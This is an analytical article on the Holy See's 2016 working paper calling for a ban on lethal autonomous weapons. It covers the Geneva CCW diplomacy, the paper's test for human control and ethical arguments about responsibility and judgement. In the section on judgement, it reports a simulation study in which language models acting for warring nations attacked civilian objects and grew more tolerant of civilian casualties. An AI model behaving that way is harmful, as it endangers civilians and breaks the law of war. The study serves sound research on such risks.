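# The Holy See's 2016 working paper on prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons

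## The paper and the April 2016 meeting in Geneva

*Elements Supporting the Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* is a working paper by the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church. The Holy See's diplomatic mission in Geneva submitted it on 7 April 2016, four days before a meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) opened in the city. The meeting was held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. The mission defined LAWS as weapons that identify, select and attack targets without human supervision, though other governments word their definitions differently. It asked the treaty's member states to prohibit LAWS before such weapons became part of warfare.

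The paper takes up five pages in the reprint by de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi. The reprint appears in *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person*, published in 2017 by the Caritas in Veritate Foundation, a Catholic body near Geneva. The mission is the paper's only named author. The paper opens with the definition, which leads to three conditions for human control of a robot. It then warns of machines with power over life and death, commanders who blame a malfunction, hackers, an arms race and the dread of people who live under such weapons. The next part covers the law of war and the judgement that, in the mission's view, no machine can exercise. The last pages, on peace, discuss trust between nations, the machine's lack of empathy and the poor record of sophisticated weapons against terrorism, and they end with the request for a ban.

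The mission quotes only two texts, a speech Pope Paul VI gave at the United Nations in 1965 and a document of the Second Vatican Council, and includes no footnotes. It offers no evidence for its claims about software, arms races and recent wars. This is common in diplomatic papers, but support for those claims has to come from other sources.

### The law and the treaty

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how the parties to a conflict may fight. Two of its rules are central to the debate on LAWS. Distinction obliges attackers to tell combatants from civilians and to aim only at combatants. Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attackers expect is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. Both rules require judgements that often have to be made quickly and with poor information. A weapon that picked its own targets would have to make these judgements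 itself or operate within limits a person had set beforehand.

Two other parts of IHL came up repeatedly in Geneva. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they adopt it. The Martens Clause keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that no specific rule covers.

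The CCW deals with weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately, and each protocol covers a particular kind. Stop Killer Robots' *Keeping Control* (2021) gives the example of Protocol IV, which in 1995 prohibited the use and transfer of blinding lasers. By the spring of 2016 the treaty had 123 parties and five protocols, according to *Report on Activities* (2016), an account of the April meeting by Wareham, coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of organisations that wants a ban.

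The parties to the CCW adopt new protocols by consensus, so a single determined objector can block one. Objections have weakened or blocked protocols before. In 1996 the parties could agree only on a weak protocol on landmines, and in 2006 they failed to deal with cluster munitions. Each time, Wareham recounts, one government (Canada, then Norway) led other states to a separate treaty outside the CCW. A CCW ban therefore needs the agreement of the states most likely to build the weapon.

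The Holy See is a permanent observer at the United Nations, but it has been a full party to the CCW since 1997, and its delegation has the same formal power to block a consensus as the American or Russian one. In a statement to the treaty's annual meeting (Holy See, 2014), Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, who then headed the mission, said its main interest was the development of IHL and respect for it. He added that the automation of war went beyond what the CCW could cover, and that a purely military view of it would be "artificially reductive".

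### From a question to a working paper

The treaty's parties put LAWS on their agenda at their annual meeting in November 2013. Tomasi addressed that meeting, and the title of his statement, *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones, November 14, 2013* (Tomasi, 2013), shows that the Holy See first discussed autonomous weapons together with drones. Remotely piloted drones already troubled the Holy See, and autonomy looked like the next step.

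At the first meeting of experts, on 13 May 2014, Tomasi asked what he called the fundamental question, whether machines, however well programmed to comply with IHL, can truly replace humans in decisions over life and death. "The answer is no," he said, according to the full text in Vatican Radio's *Archbishop Tomasi* (2014). He gave two reasons, which he did not always keep separate. The first was that machines would fail at the task, because distinction and proportionality require human qualities that machines lack. The second was that even a machine that applied both rules correctly would still lack compassion, insight and the aversion to killing that soldiers sometimes show. New software could in principle overcome the first objection but not the second. Tomasi also cited the protocol on blinding lasers as a model for acting early. Wareham (2014), in *Report on Activities*, counted the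 Holy See among the five states that called for a ban at that meeting.

A much longer paper followed on 16 April 2015, for the second meeting of experts. The mission drew on Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas for its account of practical judgement, and on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas for the thought that moral responsibility begins in meeting another person face to face. It closed with three risks:

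- Loss of responsibility: authorities whose robots kill civilians could blame technical faults.
- Dehumanisation: a war without people on the field leaves no opening for compassion or reconciliation.
- Loss of political control, which the mission called "depolitization": leaders whom the machines outpace would end up deciding "not to decide anymore".

In 2015 the mission wanted to prohibit weapons that combined lethal force with a possible loss of effective control, rather than autonomy as such. It defined an autonomous weapon as one that can innovate, adopting behaviour its user neither foresaw nor prescribed. The prohibition could also cover an automatic weapon if it was able to escape its operators' control. Vatican Radio (2015) similarly reported that Tomasi told the meeting it would be wise to prohibit lethal robotic weapons that humans cannot effectively control.

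The 2016 paper is less than half as long. It keeps much of the moral case in shortened form, including the points about the evasion of responsibility, the judgement that no algorithm can supply and the danger of being dazzled by a machine's performance. It still uses Levinas's phrase "face of the other" but no longer names him, Aristotle or Aquinas. The mission also dropped its passages on robotic espionage and technologically enhanced soldiers and, more surprisingly, its argument about political control. At the April 2016 meeting, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, raised a related worry when he recalled the nuclear false alarm of 1983, in which human judgement prevented an escalation.

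The 2016 paper added three things to the 2015 text. The mission now defined autonomy by the absence of human supervision, so that a weapon that never rewrites its own program can still count as autonomous, and it said what human control would require. It argued that high-technology weapons do not win present-day wars. And it addressed its request directly to the CCW. It also softened its position on research. In 2015 it had considered a prohibition that covered the research behind such weapons, but in 2016 it asked for caution about research and development. In a statement that Vatican Radio (2016) published that December, the delegation described the two texts as "a position paper and a working paper". The labels fit, since the 2015 text sets out a moral outlook and the 2016 text offers a definition that negotiators could work on.

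### The meeting of 11 to 15 April 2016

Ambassador Michael Biontino of Germany chaired the meeting, as he had the year before. Wareham counted 94 countries, up from 87 in 2014 and 90 in 2015: 82 parties to the treaty, one signatory and 11 states outside it. *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* (2016), an essay by a participant who regards a preventive ban as illusory, puts the figure at 95. These are the two fullest accounts of the week, and their agreement on most of the facts is reassuring because they come from opposite sides of the argument.

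The meeting was informal and could not make binding decisions. Its mandate, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA 2016), allowed the experts to discuss the subject and, for the first time, to recommend further work by consensus to the treaty's Fifth Review Conference in December. Biontino had invited governments to send papers on their policies in advance, but only Canada, France, the Holy See, Japan and Switzerland did. Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič, Tomasi's successor, presented the Holy See's paper on the opening day.

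Switzerland's paper is the most instructive comparison because it also offered a definition. It proposed a "compliance-based" approach and described LAWS as weapons that can replace a person, wholly or partly, in tasks that IHL governs in the use of force, especially targeting. This definition focuses on the task, with little reference to human control. It is broad and deliberately neutral, because Swiss delegates thought it premature to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable systems or to adopt a ban. Under their approach, one would first ask which legal duties a machine was taking over and then whether it could meet them.

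For the Holy See, that order of questions leaves out the main one, which is whether removing the human from a decision to kill is permissible at all, however reliable the machine. Mauri, in the legal study *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, observes that it is among the few states to ask this first. It would therefore object even to a weapon with a perfect record, which would satisfy the Swiss test. Neither paper treats the word "lethal" as decisive, since the Swiss also had attacks on property in mind and the Holy See saw serious problems with unsupervised robots that carry non-lethal weapons. The Swiss approach drew more support at the meeting. New Zealand and Canada spoke in favour of it, and even Russia, which declined to offer its own definition, called the Swiss one interesting.

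Sixteen states said that LAWS did not yet exist. They included the United States, Russia, Israel, France and the United Kingdom, but also Egypt, Ecuador and Mexico, which wanted a ban. The two camps drew opposite conclusions from this. An Egyptian delegate asked why it was difficult to ban weapons that nobody had. The British answered that "it is too soon to ban something we cannot define".

The states that said fully autonomous weapons did not exist also agreed less than they appeared to, because they did not all define such weapons the same way. British delegates described a fully autonomous weapon as one that understands what a commander intends and acts on it, and French delegates described it as one with no link to the chain of command. Hardly any machine would meet either description, but a far simpler one might meet the Holy See's definition if it found and attacked its targets unsupervised.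 Michael Meier, who spoke for the American delegation, was careful to exclude existing defensive systems such as the Patriot missile battery from the discussion.

Five states, Algeria, Chile, Costa Rica, Mexico and Nicaragua, joined the call for a preventive ban during the week, bringing the number of supporters to 14. The others were Bolivia, Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Ghana, the Holy See, Pakistan, Palestine and Zimbabwe. *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* points out that none of the 14 could build LAWS on its own, then or in the foreseeable future, while the powerful states that could build them opposed even a moratorium. Under a consensus rule, that opposition greatly reduced the chances of a ban, though it does not refute the case for one.

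Israel's delegation rejected a preventive ban outright, proposed to go "step by step", and suggested that LAWS might bring military and even humanitarian advantages. The United Kingdom saw no need for a ban as long as states used legal reviews to make sure that a weapon could be used lawfully before they approved it.

France gave the fullest reasons. Its delegates argued that a ban was premature because LAWS are not intrinsically contrary to IHL and might, in some circumstances, comply with it better than humans do. They also doubted that any army would want a weapon cut off from its commanders, and called such a system "militarily useless". That alone is an odd reason to resist a ban, since a state loses nothing by renouncing a useless weapon. France was presumably concerned that a loose definition could cover weapons that armies already have.

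The American position was more guarded. In his opening statement, *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, Meier (2016) recalled that Pentagon policy "neither encourages nor prohibits" the development of LAWS. He asked delegates to keep learning about the subject "rather than trying to decide possible outcomes", but did not explicitly reject a ban. Many delegations used the phrase "meaningful human control" for the role humans should keep in any use of force. Meier found it too subjective to be helpful and preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment". For the near term, he wanted a non-binding document on how states should conduct legal reviews of weapons.

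Biontino needed four drafts to bring everyone to a common text. Under this text, the Review Conference "may decide to establish" a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a formal body open to all states, which would look for a working definition and "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options". The text describes the human role as "appropriate human involvement". *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* notes that this phrase had the advantage that nobody had used it before. Biontino also wrote a 16-page report on the discussions in his personal capacity, which the states did not adopt.

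The Holy See had asked for a courageous decision, but the meeting recommended further discussion in a more formal setting. Two attendees, writing in Just Security's *The International Discussion Continues* (2016), noted that the "options" could in theory be anything from more discussion to a treaty banning the weapons. They also reported that a Russian delegate warned in the closing session that Russia might withdraw from the consensus if the new group became more than a place for discussion. Many delegations had favoured about six weeks of meetings over 2017 and 2018. When the Review Conference set up the group in December, it allotted ten days for 2017, as the United Nations' *Final report* (2017) records.

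## How the paper defines autonomy and human control

The Holy See's working paper, as reprinted by de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi, defines an autonomous weapon as one "capable of identifying, selecting and triggering action on a target without human supervision". The weapon does not have to learn or be very intelligent. A crude machine that searched for hot engines and fired at them would qualify if nobody supervised it. A weapon could also be autonomous only temporarily, such as during a ten-minute radio failure that leaves it unsupervised.

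Very different machines fit this description, and the mission therefore added three measures for telling them apart:

- Supervision: how much of it there is, how long it lasts, and whether the autonomous mode can end. A person may switch that mode off from outside, or a system inside the machine may hand control back to a person.
- Behaviour: whether a fixed algorithm determines everything the machine might do, or whether the machine can learn and rewrite its own program.
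- Environment: its geographical boundaries, its contents (people and goods) and the events likely to happen there. The mission called an environment "controlled" if people know all of this and "open" if they do not.

The second measure depends on the difference between knowing everything a machine might do and knowing what it will do next. The mission saw no particular problem with an unarmed autonomous robot in a known environment if its whole range of behaviour is foreseeable, lawful and ethical, even if nobody can predict what it will do at a given moment. Dominique Lambert, a professor at the University of Namur who wrote the main essays in the 2017 book, compares this to a coin toss, where the person tossing the coin knows it will land heads or tails but not which.

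Lambert adds that people should also know how probable each behaviour is, a requirement the mission left out. This matters for weapons because a list of behaviours can be complete but too coarse to be useful, since every gun either fires or does not. A commander needs to know how often the gun will misidentify a bus as an army truck. That depends on how many buses are nearby, so nobody can assess the gun's behaviour apart from its environment.

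A machine that rewrites its own program has no such list, in the mission's view. Its example is a robot that enters a nuclear power plant to repair equipment. The robot is unarmed and the site has a well-marked perimeter, but nobody knows what the robot might do beside the reactor, because it can reprogram itself. The example is slightly awkward because the mission introduced it to show the danger of open environments, and few workplaces are better charted than a nuclear plant. It better illustrates that a fence is little help when the machine inside it is unpredictable. The mission granted that repair and rescue robots need some freedom, as long as they never do things "that we condemn or dread".

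### The test for "significant" control

The mission then combined the three measures into a test. Human control over a partly autonomous robot can be "significant" if:

1. a person supervises the robot and can switch off its autonomous mode at any time;
2. people know all of its possible behaviours;
3. people have marked out its environment completely and know what is in it and what is likely to happen there.

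It is natural to read the test as requiring all three conditions, because the mission went on to say that an armed robot is likely to raise serious legal or ethical problems if it lacks supervision or if it operates in an open environment. Read strictly, though, the word "if" in the test makes the conditions sufficient and leaves open whether control could be significant without one of them. Oddly, the sentence about armed robots does not mention unpredictable behaviour, which was the problem with the robot in the power plant.

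A larger difficulty is that the definition and the test give different results for many weapons, and the mission did not say which of them the ban should follow. It asked states to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, which it defined as weapons without supervision. A weapon with an attentive operator and a working off switch falls outside that definition, at least while the operator is watching, but it fails the test if it operates in an open environment. A protocol based on the definition would not prohibit this weapon, while one based on the test probably would.

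### Three weapons under the test

The mission did not apply its test to any actual weapon, so the conclusions in the three illustrative cases that follow are not the mission's.

The first example is a ship's defence gun that detects incoming missiles by radar and shoots at them automatically. It meets the first two conditions because a sailor can switch off the automatic mode, and a fixed program makes it fire at objects that approach the ship at a certain speed and on a certain course. The third condition, which concerns knowledge of the environment, is harder to meet. The gun's range limits that environment to a few kilometres of open sea, where there are few people, but a friendly helicopter or a fishing boat may appear unannounced. In waters closed to other traffic, the gun nearly meets the third condition, though it still fails if people must know the environment perfectly.

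A loitering munition is a small aircraft that circles over an area, searches for a target and dives onto it. Suppose an army sends one with a fixed program over a town to look for armoured vehicles, while an operator watches its video and can call it off. It would still fail the paper's test, because nobody can know who is in the streets of an inhabited town or what will happen there in the next half hour. Neither better software nor a more careful operator would make the town predictable. The requirement for predictable surroundings is the strictest part of the test, and since wars are now often fought in towns, it would rule out much of what armies want such weapons for.

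The third weapon is a drone that keeps learning in use, so that each flight changes how it recognises targets. It fails the second condition anywhere, even over an empty desert with a supervisor at the switch, because the mission held that a reprogrammable machine's behaviour is unpredictable by definition. A drone whose makers train it beforehand and then freeze its program is a less clear case. It seems to meet the condition because it does not rewrite itself. But if it recognises targets with a neural network, nobody can list in advance every image that it will take for a tank. The mission tied predictability to reprogramming, but a network can be unpredictable even when its program is frozen.

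### What the test leaves open

The mission wrote of an environment "perfectly" circumscribed and known, which no battlefield is. Its 2015 paper suggests that the condition on the weapon's behaviour is just as hard to meet. There the mission said that nobody can absolutely guarantee that an armed robot will never do what its user has forbidden, however sophisticated the software. It cited logical limits established by the theory of algorithms, as well as bugs, viruses and hacking. It was presumably thinking of the proof that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether the program will ever do a given thing. Engineers can still prove a great deal about one particular program, especially a small one. But hardly any computerised weapon would meet a standard of certainty, so if the mission meant a lower standard, it needed to say how much people must know.

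A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last three kilometres in ten seconds. A sailor can decide beforehand whether to turn on the gun that fires at it, and can turn the gun off after a mistake, but can hardly judge each burst of fire. The sailor could therefore disable the autonomous mode "at any time" and still be too late to prevent a mistaken shot. Requiring this ability gives people a useful way to stop the machine, but it does not ensure that a person decides on each target.

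The status of non-lethal weapons is also unclear. The mission worried about robots that carry them but asked to prohibit only lethal systems. Lambert says more specifically that military police should avoid putting tasers, tear gas or incapacitating gas on unpredictable robots.

### Rival definitions

Under the mission's definition, a weapon is autonomous only when it operates without human "supervision". The Red Cross (ICRC) uses a different test. Its *Autonomous weapons* (2016), a statement to the April meeting, describes weapons that select and attack targets "without human intervention". PACE, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, quotes the fuller version in a draft resolution, which refers to "autonomy in its critical functions", meaning selection and attack. A sailor who watches the ship's gun and lets it fire is supervising without intervening. The gun is therefore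 autonomous under the Red Cross definition, but under the mission's it is autonomous only if the sailor stops watching. The treaty's expert group has moved towards the Red Cross wording. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft on which the group had found provisional consensus that December, describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention.

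The British definition, by contrast, is very narrow, since it requires a weapon to understand its commander's intent. None of the three weapons above would qualify, not even the learning drone, which gets better at finding trucks without understanding why the commander wants them destroyed. Britain defined autonomy by what the machine can do, whereas the Holy See defined it by the absence of a person.

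In *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016), a briefing for the same April meeting, the British organisation Article 36 instead proposed to understand LAWS as autonomous weapons "operating without the necessary forms of human control". Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit Article 36 with putting human control at the centre of the debate. Under its definition, states first settle what control is necessary, and any autonomous weapon that lacks it is a LAWS. This removes the gap between the mission's definition and its test, because any weapon that fails the test is one to prohibit. But the definition has no content until states agree on the necessary control, and a government that opposes a ban can keep disagreeing.

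Richard Moyes, who presented the briefing, listed four elements of control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the context; timely human judgement and action, with the possibility of timely intervention; and accountability. The first three overlap with the mission's conditions but are less demanding, since accurate information is less than complete knowledge. The requirement that intervention be timely addresses the weakness of the off switch, because an intervention that comes too late does not count. The mission also cared about accountability, but it treated the loss of accountability as a reason for a ban and did not include accountability in its test.

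The mission's test also differs from Article 36's proposal in what it covers, which may matter more in practice. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, Article 36 wanted the law to require meaningful control over individual attacks. The mission's test instead applies to a robot and the place where it operates. An operator could therefore satisfy it by supervising a machine that carries out fifty attacks in a well-charted area, without judging any of them individually.

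### How the Holy See has redrawn the line

The Holy See offered definitions both before and after the one in its 2016 paper. The 2015 definition joined lethal force to a possible loss of effective control. It made that loss the ground for prohibition, so the definition itself served as the test. But it gave negotiators no way to tell when control was effective, beyond a demand for "absolute human supervision" of anything lethal. The 2016 paper tried to provide a way to tell with its three conditions.

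Lambert's 2017 essay sorts robots by what people still control. A person steers a "controlled" robot throughout, as with most military drones of the time. A "supervised" robot steers itself but a person can step in, while an "autonomous" robot steers itself with nobody able to step in. A supervised or autonomous robot is also "innovative" if no person controls its programming or its learning, because nobody then knows everything it might do. Lambert calls supervision "strong" when people can step in and also control the programming and the learning, and holds that significant supervision must be at least strong.

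Lambert would ban innovative armed robots. Two members of the Geneva mission, Antoine Abi Ghanem and Stefano Saldi, wrote in the book's editorial that "we must certainly consider" prohibiting research and development of armed robots whose programming, steering and learning all lack human supervision. This is a much smaller class than the one the mission had defined a year earlier. A munition with a fixed program that searches for targets over a town, with no link to an operator, is plainly autonomous under the 2016 definition, but it is not innovative, and the prohibition the editorial considers would not cover it. Lambert does say that lawyers and ethicists have to consider such weapons too. Lambert's essay also assumes that a robot can be recovered after use, so it excludes cruise missiles. Taken literally, this would also exclude a munition that blows itself up on its target. The book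 is a foundation's publication and did not replace the mission's position, but it shows how far people close to the mission differed over what to forbid.

By 2021 the mission was giving more concrete examples. In August, according to Catholic Review (2021), it warned the expert group that swarms of small "kamikaze" drones in urban areas could, without direct human supervision, misidentify their targets because of an undetected bias. For the treaty's Sixth Review Conference that December, it submitted another working paper, *Translating Ethical Concerns into a Normative and Operational Framework*, which UNODA lists as CCW/CONF.VI/WP.3.

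Monsignor John Putzer, then in charge of the mission, told the conference that supervision should be "adequate, meaningful, and consistent". In *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots*, Zengarini (2021) reports what each word meant. Adequate supervision preserves ethical principles and compliance with IHL. Meaningful supervision keeps the human person as the guide for research, development and use, even where no specific rule applies. Consistent supervision means that a weapon can never contradict the main purpose or result that the human authority has set for its intervention.

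Only the last of these resembles an engineering requirement, and it is looser than the corresponding 2016 requirement. People no longer have to know everything the machine might do, provided that it cannot act contrary to its purpose. But a weapon could act in line with its purpose and still kill the wrong people in the process. Putzer asked for negotiations on a binding instrument and, until they succeeded, a moratorium on the development and use of LAWS. In May 2025 the Holy See Mission (2025) in New York backed a treaty that would prohibit LAWS by 2026, and by then it too was using the common phrase "meaningful human control".

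The Holy See's position paper of 19 November 2026, submitted to the Seventh Review Conference, changed the criteria for prohibition. Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that its central request was a moratorium on developing and using LAWS, with "a clear and specific prohibition" of those that target people and those likely to kill or injure people by accident. InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) explains that the moratorium would apply during negotiations, and the resulting treaty would prohibit those two kinds of weapon and regulate all the others. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, had called for a similar mix of prohibitions and restrictions. Silverman (2026), in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must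 be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*, quotes their joint statement of August, which described the autonomous targeting of humans by machines as a "moral red line".

The 2026 paper keeps human control as a general duty. According to Payne (2026), in *Santa Sé pede à ONU proibição de armas autônomas com inteligência artificial*, decisions over life and death in war must stay under effective, conscious and responsible control. PCh24.pl's *Stolica Apostolska podkreśla* (2026) reports that the Holy See now also warns that people who rely too much on automated assessments may lose their independent judgement even while they are officially in charge. This warning describes the sailor at the gun better than the 2016 test, which checked only whether the switch worked.

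The new line classifies the three weapons differently. A treaty would probably regulate the ship's gun rather than prohibit it, because the gun shoots at missiles over water. The munition over the town is prohibited if it counts as a LAWS and can be expected to kill bystanders, whether or not an operator is watching the video. The learning drone, which failed the 2016 test everywhere, might now be allowed under rules if it attacked only unmanned radar stations in a desert. A weapon that hunts tanks is harder to classify because it kills the crew of the vehicle it picks out, and those deaths are not accidental. The prohibition covers it only if attacking a crewed vehicle counts as targeting human beings.

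## The ethical and legal arguments

Some of the arguments against lethal autonomous weapons in the Holy See's 2016 paper concern relations between states, such as the fear that these weapons make war more likely. Others concern who is responsible for a killing, what judgement it requires, and whether anyone is present who could relent. The paper presents its arguments in loose paragraphs and leaves out steps, so the numbered premises here are reconstructions.

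### Responsibility

1. When an autonomous weapon kills civilians, the people who used it can blame a technical fault.
2. People who expect to escape blame take less care to avoid killing civilians.
3. States should not adopt weapons that weaken this care.
4. Therefore states should not adopt autonomous weapons.

This argument is about incentives, so it works even if somebody is always responsible, as long as that person can easily deny it. The Holy See's diplomats have also made a stronger claim. Tomasi spoke in 2014 of an "accountability vacuum" in which nobody could be sufficiently accountable, and Jurkovič warned in April 2016 of "a total lack of accountability". That claim is hard to reconcile with the mission's own 2015 paper, which de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi also reprint. The 2015 paper left final responsibility with the authority that set the machine to work, and it quoted an old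 legal maxim that whoever acts through another is treated as having acted in person.

British military doctrine similarly assigns legal responsibility to the last person who ordered the specific activity, so an operator or commander answers for what the weapon does. Article 91 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also prevents an accountability vacuum by making a state responsible for everything the members of its armed forces do. The state may owe compensation for violations, and the victims' government does not have to identify the officer or programmer who made the mistake.

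Both answers identify someone to blame, but a court may still be unable to punish anyone. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and a commander who expected a weapon to hit a tank did not intend to hit a bus. The rule that makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes is little help, because a machine cannot commit a crime. Lawyers also disagree about whether an unforeseeable malfunction violates IHL. When a state does pay compensation, the money comes from the public, which does little to deter the officer who chose the weapon. The British objection therefore refutes the claim about a vacuum but not the claim about incentives.

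But the argument gives only limited support to a ban. Users of a missile with faulty guidance can make the same excuse, and an autonomous weapon makes it more plausible because more can go wrong between the order and the explosion. States could remove the excuse by making whoever deploys such a weapon liable for its errors regardless of fault. They could also require the weapon to record what its sensors detected and why it fired, which might give investigators better evidence than a frightened soldier's memory. For the incentive to justify a prohibition, the mission also needed to argue that states would not adopt such rules or would not enforce them against their own officers. It did not, though the claim is plausible because armies mostly investigate themselves. The mission's only evidence was a comparison with social networks, where people attack others from behind a screen without noticing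 the damage, and that comparison applies equally to artillery crews.

The Holy See has since opposed giving robots an "electronic personality" or the legal status of a person. Mauri recounts that Jurkovič told the treaty's expert group in 2017 that doing so would be dangerous. It would make it easier for commanders to excuse themselves by blaming the robot, which could not be imprisoned.

### Judgement

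The mission was willing to assume, for the sake of argument, that machines could tell combatants from civilians. It still denied that they could apply the law:

1. Proportionality requires weighing civilian harm against military advantage, and nobody can fully express these as quantities.
2. Respect for the law sometimes requires going beyond its letter to preserve its spirit.
3. Machines can only calculate and follow rules, even when they can rewrite their own programs.
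4. Therefore no machine can apply IHL properly.

Suppose soldiers at a checkpoint have orders to fire on any unmarked vehicle that fails to stop. One of them sees that the approaching van is an ambulance whose markings have burnt off. The order literally covers the van, but the soldier knows that nobody meant it to. A machine with the same order would fire unless a programmer had anticipated this situation.

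The mission asked whether it would be legitimate, or even possible, to replace a judge with a machine. As its 2015 paper explains, a judge has to decide what kind of act a set of facts amounts to, fill gaps in the law, settle conflicts between norms and give vague terms a meaning. The mission thought that no formal system, including deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission), could reproduce this work. It called the ability these systems lack "prudence", which it used in the sense of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas to mean the virtue of applying general knowledge to particular cases, which people acquire through experience. It also asked how anyone could program a system to break its own rules.

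The comparison with a judge shows well enough that applying law takes more than deduction, but it fits war less well. A judge hears both sides, takes weeks to decide and gives reasons that a higher court can review, whereas a soldier may have two seconds to decide and no lawyer to consult. Much human fighting would also fail a standard based on a court's deliberation.

#### Do machines only follow rules?

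The third premise is ambiguous. Every program, including one that learns, follows instructions at some level. But the instructions in a neural network are mostly arithmetic, and none is a rule such as "fire if the vehicle is unmarked". Nobody writes down the patterns the network uses to sort cases, and it can respond to features that its makers never listed. Experiments are needed to find out whether a machine applies legal rules rigidly, because following rules of arithmetic does not show that it does.

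One experiment suggests that the mission was right about at least one model. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier study. They varied how sympathetic the defendant appeared and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions but sympathy did not, whereas the human judges had responded to sympathy. Norton, an American bankruptcy judge, highlights their suggestion that this apparent weakness in the human judges is a strength, because judges can depart from a rule when it would lead to a bad outcome. She also notes that the model decided the case much as law students had. Still, being swayed by sympathy for a defendant is a poor example of preserving the spirit of the law, and some would call it bias.

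Newer models look less like strict rule-followers. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Sonnet 4, for two human biases. Prestige swayed the models less than it sways people, but they showed a stronger "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to think better of people's characters because someone has wronged them. A program that only applied legal rules would show neither bias. The models had evidently picked up habits of judgement that nobody wrote into them as rules, and their answers varied from one run to the next. This counts against the mission's premise but gives little reason to favour using the models, since prudence means departing from a rule for a good reason.

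*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested legal interpretation more directly, by giving models the exam for members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber. Non-experts could mistake the models' judgments for professional work, but while 72% of the facts were correct, less than 40% of the legal reasoning was. The examining committee complained that the models missed the purpose and context of the rules, which is almost exactly the mission's point about the spirit of the law. The best model tested was GPT-4.1, which newer systems have long since overtaken, so the scores don't show the limits of the technology. According to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, surveys suggest that a majority of American federal judges use AI in some capacity, and one appellate judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". These judges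 still sign their own decisions, and the mission wanted people to remain responsible for the use of weapons in the same way.

The evidence on targeting is more alarming. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which language models acted for the warring nations. All three models attacked some civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. They also tolerated more civilian casualties as the fighting went on, with an index of that tolerance rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The models therefore failed at distinction, the one task the mission had been willing to concede that machines could do. But LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, while Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. So large a gap suggests that the fault does not lie simply in being a machine. Drinkall used ordinary commercial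 models, now old, and does not claim to predict how a system adapted for military use would behave.

#### Can anyone put numbers on proportionality?

Armed forces already count part of what the mission called unquantifiable. Drinkall's index borrows from the "non-combatant casualty value" of military doctrine, which American forces have used to decide when a strike needs a more senior officer's approval. Planners can estimate how many bystanders a bomb will kill, but they cannot calculate how many deaths destroying a bridge would justify.

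A modeller can always put numbers on proportionality, but these depend on the modeller's choices, even though they look objective. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) describes a simulated planning cell in which a person and an AI agent assess proportionality together. Their assessment is lawful at first, but under high uncertainty the score for military advantage turns sharply negative while the expected harm stays high. One reason is that the model bases military advantage partly on how much authority has passed to the AI, which has little to do with the value of the target.

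Human commanders apply the proportionality test without a formula, so the lack of one does not prove that a machine could never apply it. A commander could set a limit beforehand, such as no expected civilian deaths for an attack on a parked truck, and the machine would then carry out a human judgement. But military value changes quickly. A bridge that mattered at noon may be worthless at one o'clock, after the enemy has crossed. The earlier the commander sets the limit, the less it reflects the situation in which the weapon fires.

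#### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, asks whether a machine could behave better in war than human soldiers do. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he proposed an "ethical governor", software that checks each intended attack against the laws of war and blocks any that would break them. He argued that a robot can hold its fire until it has identified its target, because it does not have to protect itself, and that it does not act out of fear or a desire for revenge. Arkin pointed to a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq, in which fewer than half agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect.

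The mission knew of this objection, though it did not name Arkin. In its 2015 paper, it answered that an officer or soldier with serious training in the law and in human values can do much to limit barbarity. That is true of good soldiers, but Arkin was comparing the machine with exhausted ones. The mission also complained that designers of "moral machines" tend to use utilitarian ethics because sums are easy to program. This criticism does not apply to Arkin's governor, which works mainly with prohibitions.

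A stronger reply is that a fault in a targeting program is in every copy, while one soldier's panic is limited to that soldier. Another is that a robot without anger would also lack the revulsion that can lead soldiers to refuse an order to commit a massacre, and a governor is no protection if the officers who give that order control its settings. Neither reply shows that machines must judge badly. Mauri calls such objections "technological" and observes that they are temporary, because they lose their force once machines perform at least as well as people. Arkin's proposal remains a hypothesis about future machines, and the mission's fourth step, that no machine could ever make the required judgments, goes beyond its evidence.

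### The human encounter

The mission's last argument does not depend on how well the machine performs:

1. Real empathy requires a body in which one can feel what another person feels.
2. A machine has no such body, so it cannot feel empathy, and it is closed to forgiveness and reconciliation.
3. Only someone capable of these responses should decide to kill a person.
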